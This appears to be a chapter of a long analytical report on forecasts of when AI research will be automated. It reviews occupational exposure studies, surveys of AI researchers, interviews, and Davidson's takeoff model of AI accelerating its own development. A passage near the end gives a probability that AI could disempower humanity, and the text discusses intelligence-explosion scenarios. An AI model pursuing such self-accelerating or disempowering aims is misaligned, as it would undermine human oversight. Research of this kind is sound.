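The raters had to imagine a worker of average expertise and a model that could process about 2,000 words at a time and had no information from the past year. Any task that required a lot of in-person contact counted as not exposed.

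Each occupation got a low, a middle and a high score. The low score counts only directly exposed tasks, the high score adds tasks exposed with extra software, and the middle score gives those added tasks half weight. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, two of them directly exposed and four exposed with extra software, scores 20%, 40% and 60%. The study's best-known findings use the middle score. About 80% of American workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and about 19% had jobs in which at least half were.

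Both people and GPT-4 rated the tasks. The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had experience judging the output of OpenAI's models, so they knew the technology much better than they knew most of the jobs. GPT-4 rated all 19,265 tasks using a slightly different version of the instructions. The human raters and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was directly exposed about 81% of the time, but each put only about 15% of tasks in that category, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance. The correlation between their answers was only 0.22, rising to 0.65 when tasks exposed through added software also counted.

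The results nearly reversed Frey and Osborne's. Better-paid and better-educated workers, the safest in 2013, were the most exposed in 2023. No workers in jobs that need little or no preparation were in occupations with more than half of their tasks exposed, compared with 35% in jobs that typically need a bachelor's degree and 26% in those that need a master's or more. The study found no exposed tasks in 34 occupations, including dishwashers, motorcycle mechanics and cement masons, to which Frey and Osborne had given probabilities of automation of 77%, 79% and 94%.

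Part of this reversal arises because Frey and Osborne included robots, while Eloundou and colleagues considered only language models. Cement masons scored zero because ChatGPT can't pour concrete, and that score doesn't indicate when a robot will. The reversal is more informative for office and creative work, where both studies assessed software. Frey and Osborne gave writers and authors a 3.8% chance of automation. The human raters in 2023 gave them a middle exposure score of 82.5%, the second highest of any occupation.

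### How research fared in the new scores

In the new scores, some skills used in research went with higher exposure and others with lower, so research did not simply move to the front. Eloundou and colleagues estimated how an occupation's exposure varied with the importance of each skill, holding the other skills constant. On the middle score, moving from the lowest to the highest importance rating was associated with 62 percentage points more exposure for programming and 47 more for writing, but 23 fewer for science and 20 fewer for critical thinking.

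AI research needs all four. If the coefficients are a guide, a language model of 2023 would speed up a researcher's coding and writing more than her scientific reasoning. That plausibly describes how people used ChatGPT that year. But the coefficients are only statistical associations across hundreds of occupations, and in many of these, science is rated as important because the work involves patients, animals or laboratory equipment. Those jobs may score low more because of the equipment than because of the reasoning.

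GPT-4 rated mathematicians 100% exposed even on the low score, which means that ChatGPT alone could halve the time for every task they do. The human raters gave them 100% only on the high score, which allowed for software that did not yet exist, and left them out of the top five on the low one. The human raters' view was surely the better one in 2023, when chatbots often made elementary mistakes in algebra. GPT-4's rating looks less absurd after the recent AI proofs, but it was not based on them.

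Frey and Osborne gave computer and information research scientists, the occupation closest to AI research, a 1.5% chance of automation because the job demands originality. Eloundou and colleagues used one of that occupation's tasks, applying "theoretical expertise and innovation" to create or apply new technology, as a worked example for their raters. They labeled the task directly exposed, reasoning that a model can learn the theoretical expertise during training.

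Both ratings could be right, since the first is about the entire job and the second is about the time one task takes. The reasons behind them are harder to reconcile. One study treated innovation as the part of the job that computers could not do, and the other treated it as knowing the theory and entering the right principles in a text box. Neither study tested a system on actual research. The raters also received the example as guidance before they began, so the high exposure ratings for similar tasks partly reflect that guidance.

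Eloundou and colleagues noticed that the exposed work included their own. They suggested that language models could help develop machine-learning models by assisting researchers with code, labelling data and producing artificial training data. They mentioned this in passing, as one way the technology could spread faster, and drew no conclusion about the order in which jobs would be automated.

### Separating ability from everything else

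Later studies found that a single exposure score combined too many factors. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) discusses a comparison of seven leading measures, which differed most on the occupations they rated as most exposed. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga think this happened because each measure combined three separate barriers: how much reasoning a task demands, what physical equipment it needs, and whether laws or professional rules allow a machine to help.

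They kept the time-halving test but rated each barrier separately on a five-point scale. They rated reasoning by asking what sort of manual a worker would need for the task. At the first level, the task is self-evident and a manual would be absurd. At the second, a complete manual could exist. At the third, a manual could give only guidelines, and two good workers might reasonably produce different results. At the fourth, it could only refer the reader to a specialist. At the fifth, which they call discovery, no manual exists because the worker is writing it.

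Three language models rated 23,850 tasks across 923 occupations. By their ratings, 40.2% of working time in the American economy goes to tasks that AI can already reason through, that need no physical equipment and that no serious rule reserves for people. Professional standards, laws and the need for a morally responsible human keep AI from doing another 19.6%.

This approach restores the old intuition that discovery is the hardest kind of thinking, but it doesn't imply that research will be automated last. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga argue that when AI can help with a task depends on the highest barrier it faces, and that the barriers fall at different speeds. Reasoning ability is improving fastest, robots more slowly, and laws slowest of all. Inventing a better way to train a language model requires the highest level of reasoning, but it happens on a computer and doesn't require a licence.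 Surgery may demand less original thought, but automating it also depends on progress in robotics and regulation. Once models reason well enough, little else would prevent the automation of AI research. The model by Autor and colleagues had only one barrier, so it did not allow for this possibility.

It is less certain how close models are to the top of the scale. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga pointed to FrontierMath, a set of about 300 original problems by professional mathematicians. The best models solved under 2% when the set appeared in November 2024. By March 2026 they solved half the problems in the three easier tiers and 38% of those in the hardest. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga took this as a sign of specialist ability, one level below discovery. The theorems AI systems have proved since would count as discovery, at least in a field where anyone can check the answer.

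Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga also cite Anthropic researchers' figures on the gap between what language models could do and what people used them for. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but actual use of Claude covered 33%. Most work in these occupations is ordinary software and support work, so the figures do not show how far AI had got in automating research.

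Rating tasks from their descriptions also doesn't test whether an AI model can do them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a researcher there trying AI on three parts of the job: rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters, writing an article from data the researcher supplied, and copying a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, a task that took the researcher about two hours of tedious clicking.

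The website looked good, but its numbers were wrong. After two rounds of comments, the article still had so many small faults that the researcher would have preferred to start again. The copying went worst. One agent could not copy and paste the whole document, and another copied the main text but made up the footnotes. Under the 2003 rule, copying should have been the first of the three tasks to be automated, because a person could write out every step. But the agents had to navigate a screen designed for people, and in that kind of work they could reliably complete only much shorter tasks than in programming.

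The researcher guessed in February 2026 that AI had an even chance of managing the website by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028, and the article by about the end of 2028. These are one person's estimates for three tasks, and agents have improved quickly since. The researcher found writing the article easier than building the website, but expected AI to manage the article later because companies have more to gain from automating code and find it hard to measure whether one article is better than another.

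## Surveys that asked AI researchers when their own job would be automated

The occupational studies judged jobs from written lists of tasks. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, and several colleagues instead asked AI researchers when machines would be able to replace them. In all three rounds of their survey, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents expected machines to drive trucks, sell goods in shops and perform surgery before they could do an AI researcher's job.

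### Four jobs and two ways of asking

For the first round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 352 responded, most of them from universities.

One set of questions named four occupations: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. An occupation counted as fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to judge feasibility rather than deployment, and to ignore any advantage a person has simply by being human, as in jury service.

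Half the respondents saw a "fixed-probabilities" version, which asked how many years it would take for the event to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half saw a "fixed-years" version, which asked how likely the event was within 10, 20 and 50 years. A consistent forecaster would give matching answers to both. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50% as the group's forecast.

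The forecasts for occupations, in years from 2016, differed by where respondents had taken their first degree:

| Occupation | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 19 | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 46 | 41 | 31 |
| AI researcher | 80 | 124 | 109 |
| All occupations | 131 | 169 | 104 |

In every region, respondents expected AI researcher to be the last of the four jobs that machines could take over. Those who had studied in North America expected this to take three times as long as it would for surgeons. The forecasts for Asia have machines able to take over every occupation five years before they can take over AI research, which is impossible because AI research is one of those occupations.

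AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives simple medians for all regions together, which show how much the wording mattered. When respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, the median answer was an even chance that machines would replace AI researchers within 50 years. When they were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, the median chance was only 10% within 50 years and 1% within 20 years. For truck drivers, both versions gave an even chance within ten years. Respondents seem to have had a fairly definite idea of when trucks might drive themselves but almost no idea of when machines might do AI research.

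The regional figures for AI researchers are all much later than 50 years, partly because respondents who expect automation very late or never pull down the average probability. If four respondents in ten see no chance of it this century, the average can reach 50% only when the other six put the chance at 83%. A sceptical minority can therefore add decades to a group's forecast, even if most respondents expect automation fairly soon.

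### The rounds of 2022 and 2023

The survey had responses from 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The number grew because Grace's team added four more publication venues and offered each participant $50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results, and a longer journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compares all three rounds.

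Compared with respondents in 2016, those in later rounds expected machines to replace truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons later, but AI researchers sooner. Much of the change for AI researchers happened in a single year. Among people who saw the fixed-probabilities version, the date by which they gave automation of the job a 50% chance was about 22 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022, with a margin of about 13 years either way. The date for surgeons moved by about six years, the date for retail salespeople by three and a half, and the date for truck drivers hardly at all. AI researcher remained the last of the four, but its date was already moving earlier relative to the others before the first detailed forecasts that placed it among the first jobs to be automated had had much time to spread.

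The same respondents also named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to become fully automatable. Grace's team sorted the answers into O*NET's job families. "Computer and Mathematical" came first with 91 answers, followed by "Life, Physical, and Social Science" with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media with 39. These were much the same jobs that Frey and Osborne had rated as safe ten years earlier.

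I would not put much weight on the exact ranking. Respondents may have had computing jobs in mind because they had just estimated when AI researchers' work would be automated, and they knew far more about what is difficult in their own work than in a nurse's. Even among the five most popular families, fewer than a third of the answers went to computing and mathematics. The question about AI researchers also seems to have been unusually hard to answer, since about one in ten people who saw the fixed-probabilities version skipped it, more than for any other question in the survey.

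The 2023 questionnaire also asked about separate pieces of research work. Each respondent considered four tasks out of 39 and estimated when each would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. Several of the tasks come close to what AI researchers do all day:

- **Improving a language model.** The system downloads an open-source model and trains it further until it scores better on a chosen benchmark. Respondents gave this at least an even chance by 2028.
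- **Replicating a published machine-learning study.** They expected this to take 12 years.
- **Running a new study and writing the paper**, at a quality that a leading conference could accept. They expected this to take 19 years.
- **Solving a long-standing mathematical problem**, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. They expected this to take 27 years.

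Respondents expected the whole job of AI researcher to take longer to automate than any of these tasks. The paper-writing task gives the system a one-sentence description of a research question, so a researcher who handed over the coding, replication and writing would still have to choose a question worth asking.

### Seventy years between every task and every job

Another pair of questions gives a stronger reason to distrust the dates. In 2023, the combined forecast of 1,714 respondents gave an even chance that by 2047 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, which Grace's team calls high-level machine intelligence. The 774 people who answered the questions about occupations gave a combined forecast of 2116 for when machines would be able to do every job.

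If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, so the forecast date for all jobs should be no later than the date for all tasks. In the surveys, it was 77 years later in 2016, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023. In 2016, respondents who were asked for the chance of automation within set numbers of years gave a median chance of 10% that machines would do every task within 20 years, and 0.01% that they would do every job.

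Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations for the gap between the answers about tasks and jobs, but do not claim to know which is right. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain the gap only if respondents expected a disaster to hold science back for most of a century, which seems unlikely. Respondents asked about jobs had also first considered four particular occupations, and thinking about a surgeon or shop assistant may have made the obstacles to automation more vivid. Some respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to.

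Respondents also estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If each area kept up the same pace, the median one would reach human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years respondents gave for all tasks and far from the 93 they gave for all jobs, which suggests that the forecast for jobs is the outlier. However, progress in one research area is a weak guide to progress on everything.

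The question about AI researchers belonged to the series about jobs. In both 2016 and 2023, respondents as a group expected machines to outperform people at every task some time before machines could do an AI researcher's job, even though that job consists of a small selection of those tasks. If asking about jobs rather than tasks adds decades to any answer, much of the long wait predicted for AI researchers may come from the format of the question and have nothing to do with research.

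The order of the four jobs is probably more reliable than the dates, because the same people ranked all four in the same format. AI researcher came last in three rounds, in both versions of the question where results for each are available, and in every region in 2016. Up to the end of 2023, then, AI researchers consistently expected their own work to be among the last to be automated, however unreliable their dates were.

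In one question, respondents judged the argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In every round, the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly right. For the other questions about an intelligence explosion, respondents had to assume that machines could already do every task. They then estimated the chance of a sudden acceleration within two years of that point (the median was 20%) and within thirty years (80%). No question let them say whether AI might speed up its own development while most other work still needed people, which is what the research-first view predicts.

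### How the forecasts have fared

Some of the forecast dates have already passed, and others have turned out to be decades too late. The years below are when the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

| Task | 2016 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | within ten years |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | within ten years |
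| Routinely find and prove publishable theorems | 2059 | 2045 |
| Run a study and write a conference-quality machine-learning paper | not asked | 2042 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | not asked | 2050 |

The 2023 respondents did not expect a machine to be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem until 2050. Three years later, in September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that they can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer has checked the proof. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours.

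The survey required a system to solve the problem "without more input from humans", and it is disputed whether OpenAI's agents did so. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had some human help with the central idea. The forecast does not depend on this case, though, since any long-standing problem would count. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a question in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. In the same month, mathematicians working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem.

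A forecast of an even chance by 2050 allows for some chance of success by 2026, so one early result would not show that the forecast was unreasonable. But there were several results within three months. They are not independent, because the same few companies produced most of them with similar systems, but a forecast that was only slightly too cautious would not have missed by 24 years.

It is harder to judge whether AI has done the survey's machine-learning research tasks. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and reviewers accepted one of them. This was an easier test than the survey's, because workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the conferences that host them. Sakana's staff also picked the three papers from a larger number that the system had produced, so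 people did some of the judging. Respondents had expected AI to write the paper eight years before it solved the mathematical problem, but AI has clearly met the survey's standard for the mathematical problem, while the workshop result falls short of the standard for the paper.

One explanation is that formal proofs, unlike most research papers, offer verifiable feedback. The respondents may have ranked research tasks by how difficult they are for people, which would put a Millennium Prize problem last. Frey and Osborne made a similar choice when they relied on scores for originality.

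The AI researchers surveyed were too optimistic about manual work and driving but too pessimistic about mathematical proofs, which is roughly the error of overlooking Moravec's paradox. In 2016, respondents expected robots to fold laundry as well as shop employees by about 2022, but respondents in 2023 still placed this in the future. Of the 18 tasks from 2016 that the researchers compared across rounds, 15 had moved later by 2022 and 2023. The 2016 respondents also expected machines to match truck drivers by 2027. That forecast was not foolish, since driverless taxis now carry passengers in American cities, but the 2023 respondents had already moved the date to about 2035.

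The assumption that intellectual work which is very hard for people must be a long way off for machines has held up badly, and the forecast for AI researchers seems to have rested partly on it. None of this tests that forecast directly, because the survey's definition requires a machine to do the whole job better and more cheaply than a person, and no machine does yet.

### Interviews about the work itself

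Interviewers have since asked smaller groups of AI researchers how their work would be automated, to get the reasons that numerical survey answers leave out. The researchers gave fairly consistent accounts of which parts would be automated first.

Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers from companies, universities and nonprofit laboratories for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, an Epoch AI report. They described their work as a cycle of forming a hypothesis, running an experiment and interpreting the result. Forming hypotheses mattered a great deal but seemed to take little of a project's time. Writing and debugging code took much longer, even for senior people who also managed others.

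All eight participants expected engineering to drive any automation over the next five years, but they disagreed sharply about how much there would be. Two thought that AI agents would be writing code and running experiments from plain-language instructions within five years. Based on how these two said they spent their time, that might cover half of their work or more. Two others expected better coding assistants with only a modest effect on research. One participant described a 20–50% gain in productivity as an extremely optimistic upper limit. The other four were in between.

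Owen also showed participants two sample tasks that evaluators might set an AI system. In one, the system replaces part of a language model's design with a more efficient variant, then retrains the model and measures the result. In the other, it finds a bug in code that runs on graphics chips. Six of the eight thought a system able to do such tasks on its own would automate a substantial share of their working hours. One had spent at least a month on different versions of the first task. Six of the eight also doubted that AI would reach that level in the near future.

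Two years later AI was writing most of the approved code at Anthropic, so the two optimists look more accurate about engineering than the two pessimists. The participants' objections have held up better. They said that agents were unreliable and struggled with open-ended goals, such as raising a model's score by whatever means worked. They also said that a researcher could not tell whether an experiment had failed because the idea was bad or because the agent's code had a bug.

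Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were at universities. Seventeen described a path in which systems that are good at coding become good at AI research. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

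Fifteen of the researchers distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas for it, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought judging ideas was the hard part, since a machine can easily generate many of them. A PhD student added that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. Most of those at frontier companies saw a fairly clear route to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome.

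Some AI researchers probably changed their minds between 2023 and 2025, but comparing these interviews with the surveys can't show it, mainly because of who took part. Grace's team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at the chosen venues, and about 15% replied in 2023. People in industry were about 60% as likely to reply as the average researcher. Fewer than one in twelve respondents had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive.

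Field and colleagues were looking for people who had thought about the automation of AI research. They invited 182 researchers and ended up with 25 participants. They found seven by searching for papers with phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", eight through workshops on related subjects, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Eleven of the 25 had worked at a frontier company. Recruiting this way is sensible for collecting arguments, and Field and colleagues say they are not measuring a consensus. But agreement among 17 of the 25 is weak evidence of what share of all AI researchers would agree.

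The surveys also used a much stricter standard than the interviews. They asked when machines could do the entire job better and more cheaply than any person, whereas the interviews asked about systems that can "meaningfully contribute" to the development of frontier models. Someone in 2025 could consistently tell an interviewer that AI would soon transform research and tell a survey that replacing the last researcher would take forty years. Owen did ask about a definite period, the next five years, but only of eight people, most of whom stressed that they had little confidence in their answers.

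## Davidson's takeoff model, in which AI research is automated ahead of the economy

Most AI researchers still expected their own job to be automated last, but a few writers had long asked what would happen if it were automated early. In a 1965 essay, I. J. Good pointed out that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can. His argument requires only that this skill not lag behind the others, and he did not claim that machines would learn it first.

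In 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, disagreed about how widely the gains would spread. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI system could overtake the rest of the world by improving its own design within one project. Hanson expected many firms to make improvements and copy or buy them from one another, which would speed up growth across the whole economy. In Yudkowsky's scenario, machines could take over AI design while most other work had hardly changed.

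Christiano argued in 2018 that large economic effects would come before very powerful AI, because somebody would first build a slightly weaker system that was already very valuable. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement and expected AI that was mediocre at improving AI to arrive before AI that was very good at it.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train AI that could transform the economy, using the human brain and evolution as points of comparison. Her "biological anchors" forecast predicted that such AI would arrive around 2050. The forecast left out partial automation. Chips, algorithms and spending improved at rates she set in advance, so an AI system that could do a third of a researcher's work did not speed up the development of the next one. In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped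 run Open Philanthropy, focused on AI that could automate the work of advancing science and technology. He thought this would be enough to transform the world, whatever other jobs such systems could do.

None of these writers predicted that research would be automated last, but they had not estimated how much AI would speed up its own development while it could do only some of the work.

### How the model works

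In 2023 Davidson, who worked with Cotra and Karnofsky, built a model in which AI research is automated ahead of the economy. He tried to use it to estimate how long a takeoff would last, measured from when AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them.

The *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by what people earn for it. A lawyer who earns $100 an hour and spends a tenth of her time on email adds $10 an hour to the weight of email, as does a clerk who earns $20 an hour and spends half his time on it. AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks would add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy if firms used it wherever it was profitable. Davidson thought the AI of early 2023 could readily do less than 1% of these tasks.

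Davidson put spending on AI software research at about 0.02% of world output, so AI could take over the entire field without noticeably changing the automated share of the economy. He therefore measured the automation of research separately, weighting each research task by its share of research.

**Training requirements.** Davidson followed Cotra in assuming that, with enough computation, developers could have trained AI to do every cognitive task using the algorithms of 2020. His best guess for the amount was 10^36 arithmetic operations, about 300 billion times what the largest publicly known training run had used by July 2022. Developers don't have to get there by buying chips alone, because he counted effective compute:

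effective compute = money spent on computing × operations per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms

If a developer doubles its budget, chips do 1.5 times as much per dollar, and new algorithms need half as many operations for the same result, effective compute rises sixfold (2 × 1.5 × 2).

Davidson guessed that AI able to do 20% of tasks would need 10^32 operations, a ten-thousandth of the amount for all tasks. He based the size of this gap on several rough clues. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 300 times as much computation as training GPT-2. He guessed that two more increases of that size would take AI from a fifth of tasks to all of them, which makes the gap roughly 100,000-fold. Comparing human brains gives a smaller gap. People with brains 10% larger score about five IQ points higher on average. If that held over a tenfold increase, it would add more than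 100 points, enough to get from someone who can do few jobs to someone who can do nearly any. A model ten times as large takes about 100 times as much computation to train, so this comparison implies a gap of about 100-fold. Davidson settled on 10,000 but thought that anything from ten to 100 million was plausible.

A formula in the model's code fills in the other percentages. With Davidson's best guesses, half of all tasks need about 5 × 10^33 operations. Under this formula, if the estimate for the hardest tasks is raised a thousandfold and the 20% figure stays the same, the computation needed to automate the easiest 5% of tasks falls to about a twelfth, although nothing about those tasks has changed.

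The length of a takeoff is roughly the size of the gap divided by the speed at which developers cross it. Davidson expected investors and governments to "wake up" once AI could readily do about 6% of the economy's tasks, and then to expand spending at rates he based partly on munitions production in the Second World War. If people still did all the research, effective compute would grow about threefold a year and developers would need eight years to cross a 10,000-fold gap. A more careful version of the calculation, with additional bottlenecks, gave twelve years.

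**AI labour.** The last step is to let AI do some of the research. In the simplest version in the *Takeoff speeds report*, research effort is

effort = *L*^(1−*f*) × *C*^*f*

Here *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI does. Research effort comes entirely from people when *f* is 0 and entirely from AI when *f* is 1. Compute grows much faster than the number of researchers, so total effort grows faster as *f* rises. If *C* grows 100% a year and human research grows 25%, AI contributes more than people do to the growth in total effort once *f* passes about a quarter. Davidson thought bottlenecks would raise the threshold to perhaps 35%.

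The extra effort improves the algorithms, which raises both *f* and *C*. Developers can then train more capable AI, which takes over more research tasks, and run more copies of it on the same computers. The model has a similar but slower loop for chip design.

The strength of the loop depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. In image recognition, efficiency had grown at about 52% a year while research spending grew at about 20%, which puts *r* at roughly 2.5. Davidson halved this to 1.25, largely because researchers in image recognition can quickly tell whether a change has worked and would probably be less efficient at something nobody had done before. The lower figure is still above 1, so software progress could keep accelerating once AI did all the research.

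The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example of how large the AI workforce might become. Davidson supposed that 20,000 good researchers take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, which is 40,000 years of work. He assumed that a doubling would take a hundred times as much work, or four million years, by the time AI could do every cognitive task. A developer that had trained such an AI in four months on 10^32 operations could then run 100 million AI researchers on a tenth of the computers it used for training. They would do four million years of work in about two weeks, though Davidson wrote "~1 months". The calculation ignores the computing power the researchers would need for experiments, and Davidson recognised that a shortage of it could slow them down.

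With his best guesses for every input, letting AI do a growing share of the research cut the takeoff from twelve years to five.

### Why Davidson put AI research earlier

Davidson built the order of automation into his model by setting lower training requirements for research tasks than for other cognitive tasks, so AI learns the research tasks sooner. Whether he was right to do so depends on arguments outside the model.

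Davidson expected AI research to be automated ahead of the economy partly because automating it seemed feasible. AI developers have a great deal of code to train on, AI research mostly doesn't involve handling physical things, and AI was already helping with it. In a 2023 interview, 80,000 Hours' *How quickly AI could transform the world*, he said that people could do most of the work of advancing AI on a laptop, except for someone who stacks chips in a data centre.

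His other reasons concern deployment. AI researchers know their own tasks better than other people's, so he expected them to automate those tasks first. He also thought they would face fewer barriers, because work with no outside customers would attract less regulation and distrust. And he expected AI research to become a very valuable part of the economy as AI approached human ability. These reasons would favour automating AI research first even if AI were equally good at everything. They count in the model because Davidson's use of "readily" includes how easily organisations could adapt.

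A reviewer of the draft asked, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, whether AI research would be automated early or late as AI crossed the gap. The reviewer saw that the work looked hard, requiring deep understanding and creativity, which is roughly why Frey and Osborne had thought computer scientists safe from automation. But AI research offers verifiable feedback on code and many benchmarks to aim at, and no industry has better means or more motive to remove the remaining obstacles.

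Davidson separately listed features that make a task easier for AI than for people. It helps if there are many examples to learn from, if checking an answer is easier than finding one, and if mistakes do little harm. Coding and small experiments have all of these features. It also helps if AI can learn the task in short stretches, which is not possible when a research project takes months to show whether it worked. Plentiful code is therefore a better reason to expect AI to write the programs early than to expect it to choose the projects early. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* later took this objection much further, arguing that AI able to replace a researcher entirely could replace most other workers too.

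Davidson's case is also stronger for software than for chips, although he often treated the two together. He assumed that about 30% of the work in chip research depends on physical equipment, such as machines that test new materials, which extra thinking by people or AI cannot replace.

### How much the order matters

Davidson expected AI to be able to do between 20% and 40% of the tasks in AI research by the time it could readily automate 20% of the economy's tasks. The low end of that range is his conservative case, in which research has no head start. He guessed that AI research would then go 1.3 times as fast as with people alone, or 1.8 times as fast if AI could do 40% of its tasks. He put the chance of a speedup smaller than 1.3 times at about 15%, and of one larger than 1.8 times at about 30%.

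If AI does a fraction *f* of the work, the simplest estimate of the speed-up is 1/(1 − *f*). At 20%, researchers can concentrate on the other 80%, and each remaining task gets 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much attention. At 40%, it gets 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as much. Davidson's guesses are slightly higher because AI systems can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did. For example, a researcher who no longer has to write her own code can try ten versions of an idea instead of spending a week deciding which one to write.

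Amdahl's law has the same formula, but there it gives the most that automation can achieve, while for Davidson it gives the least. Amdahl's law assumes that doing more of the automated part is useless. Davidson allowed some of it to make up for scarce human work, and he controlled how much with a number called ρ. With unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, the speed-up reaches

1/(1 − *f*)^(1 − 1/ρ)

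His best guess for ρ was −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. As ρ becomes more negative, the human tasks limit total output more and the exponent falls towards 1, its value in Amdahl's law.

| Share of AI research tasks that AI does | Least speed-up, 1/(1 − *f*) | Davidson's guess | Most speed-up, 1/(1 − *f*)^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.3 | 1.95 |
| 40% | 1.67 | 1.8 | 4.63 |

Davidson offered 1.3 and 1.8 as rough guesses and did not derive them from the formula. They are close to the formula's minimum, so he seems to have expected little benefit from the extra AI labour at this stage. One plausible reason is that computing power limits how many experiments researchers can run, however many AI systems are available to propose them. The speed-ups are also temporary unless AI keeps taking over more tasks, because faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner.

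Automating research first also changes how long the takeoff appears to last. Davidson gave separate odds for tasks in the economy and tasks in AI research, assuming in both cases that AI learns to do everything before 2100.

| Length of takeoff | Chance, counted over the economy | Chance, counted over AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

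The odds are lower for AI research because Davidson assumes that it is easier to automate than the economy as a whole. Suppose that AI can readily do 20% of AI research in 2030, 20% of the economy's tasks in 2032, and all of both by 2035. The takeoff then lasts five years measured from the research milestone and three measured from the economic one. When AI can do 20% of research, it is still too weak to speed up its own progress much, but by the time it can do 20% of the economy's tasks, it has been helping researchers for two years.

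Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he thought plausible. The median takeoff lasted about four years before he allowed for research being easier to automate than other work, and about three years afterwards. When he tested how much each input mattered, the head start for research came fifth, behind the total amount of computation needed, the size of the gap, the difficulty of dividing research among many workers, and the returns to software research.

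These medians are approximate. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary of the same model, gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years and full automation by 2045, while Davidson's own summary gives 2.9 years and 2043.

Davidson expected the wider economy to adopt AI much more slowly than AI research would, even for tasks AI could readily do. If developers managed to make AI reliably do what people want, he thought it would take roughly ten years to go from using AI in 20% of economic tasks to using it in more than 95%, because workers and firms would resist and governments would be cautious. In AI research, he expected AI to be used soon after it was able to do the work. He therefore gave about a 15% chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before it was adding $3 trillion a year to the world economy, not counting its work on AI itself.

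### An objection to the evidence for the gap

The most serious criticism in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* is about the 10,000-fold gap, the model's second most important input. The gap is supposed to measure how much harder the hardest work is for AI than the easiest, but some of Davidson's evidence instead measures how much AI improves within a single kind of work.

In Go, the clearest example, Davidson calculated that a program needs between ten and 1,000 times more training to get from intermediate amateur to the best in the world. The reviewer replied that AI had gone through the entire human range in Go but had not begun to in other fields, so the training needed to improve within Go is little guide to the training needed to get from Go to, say, running a hospital ward. Evidence from brain size has a similar weakness, since it treats ability as a single scale on which a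 cleverer system is better at everything, whereas AI can be excellent at one task and useless at the next.

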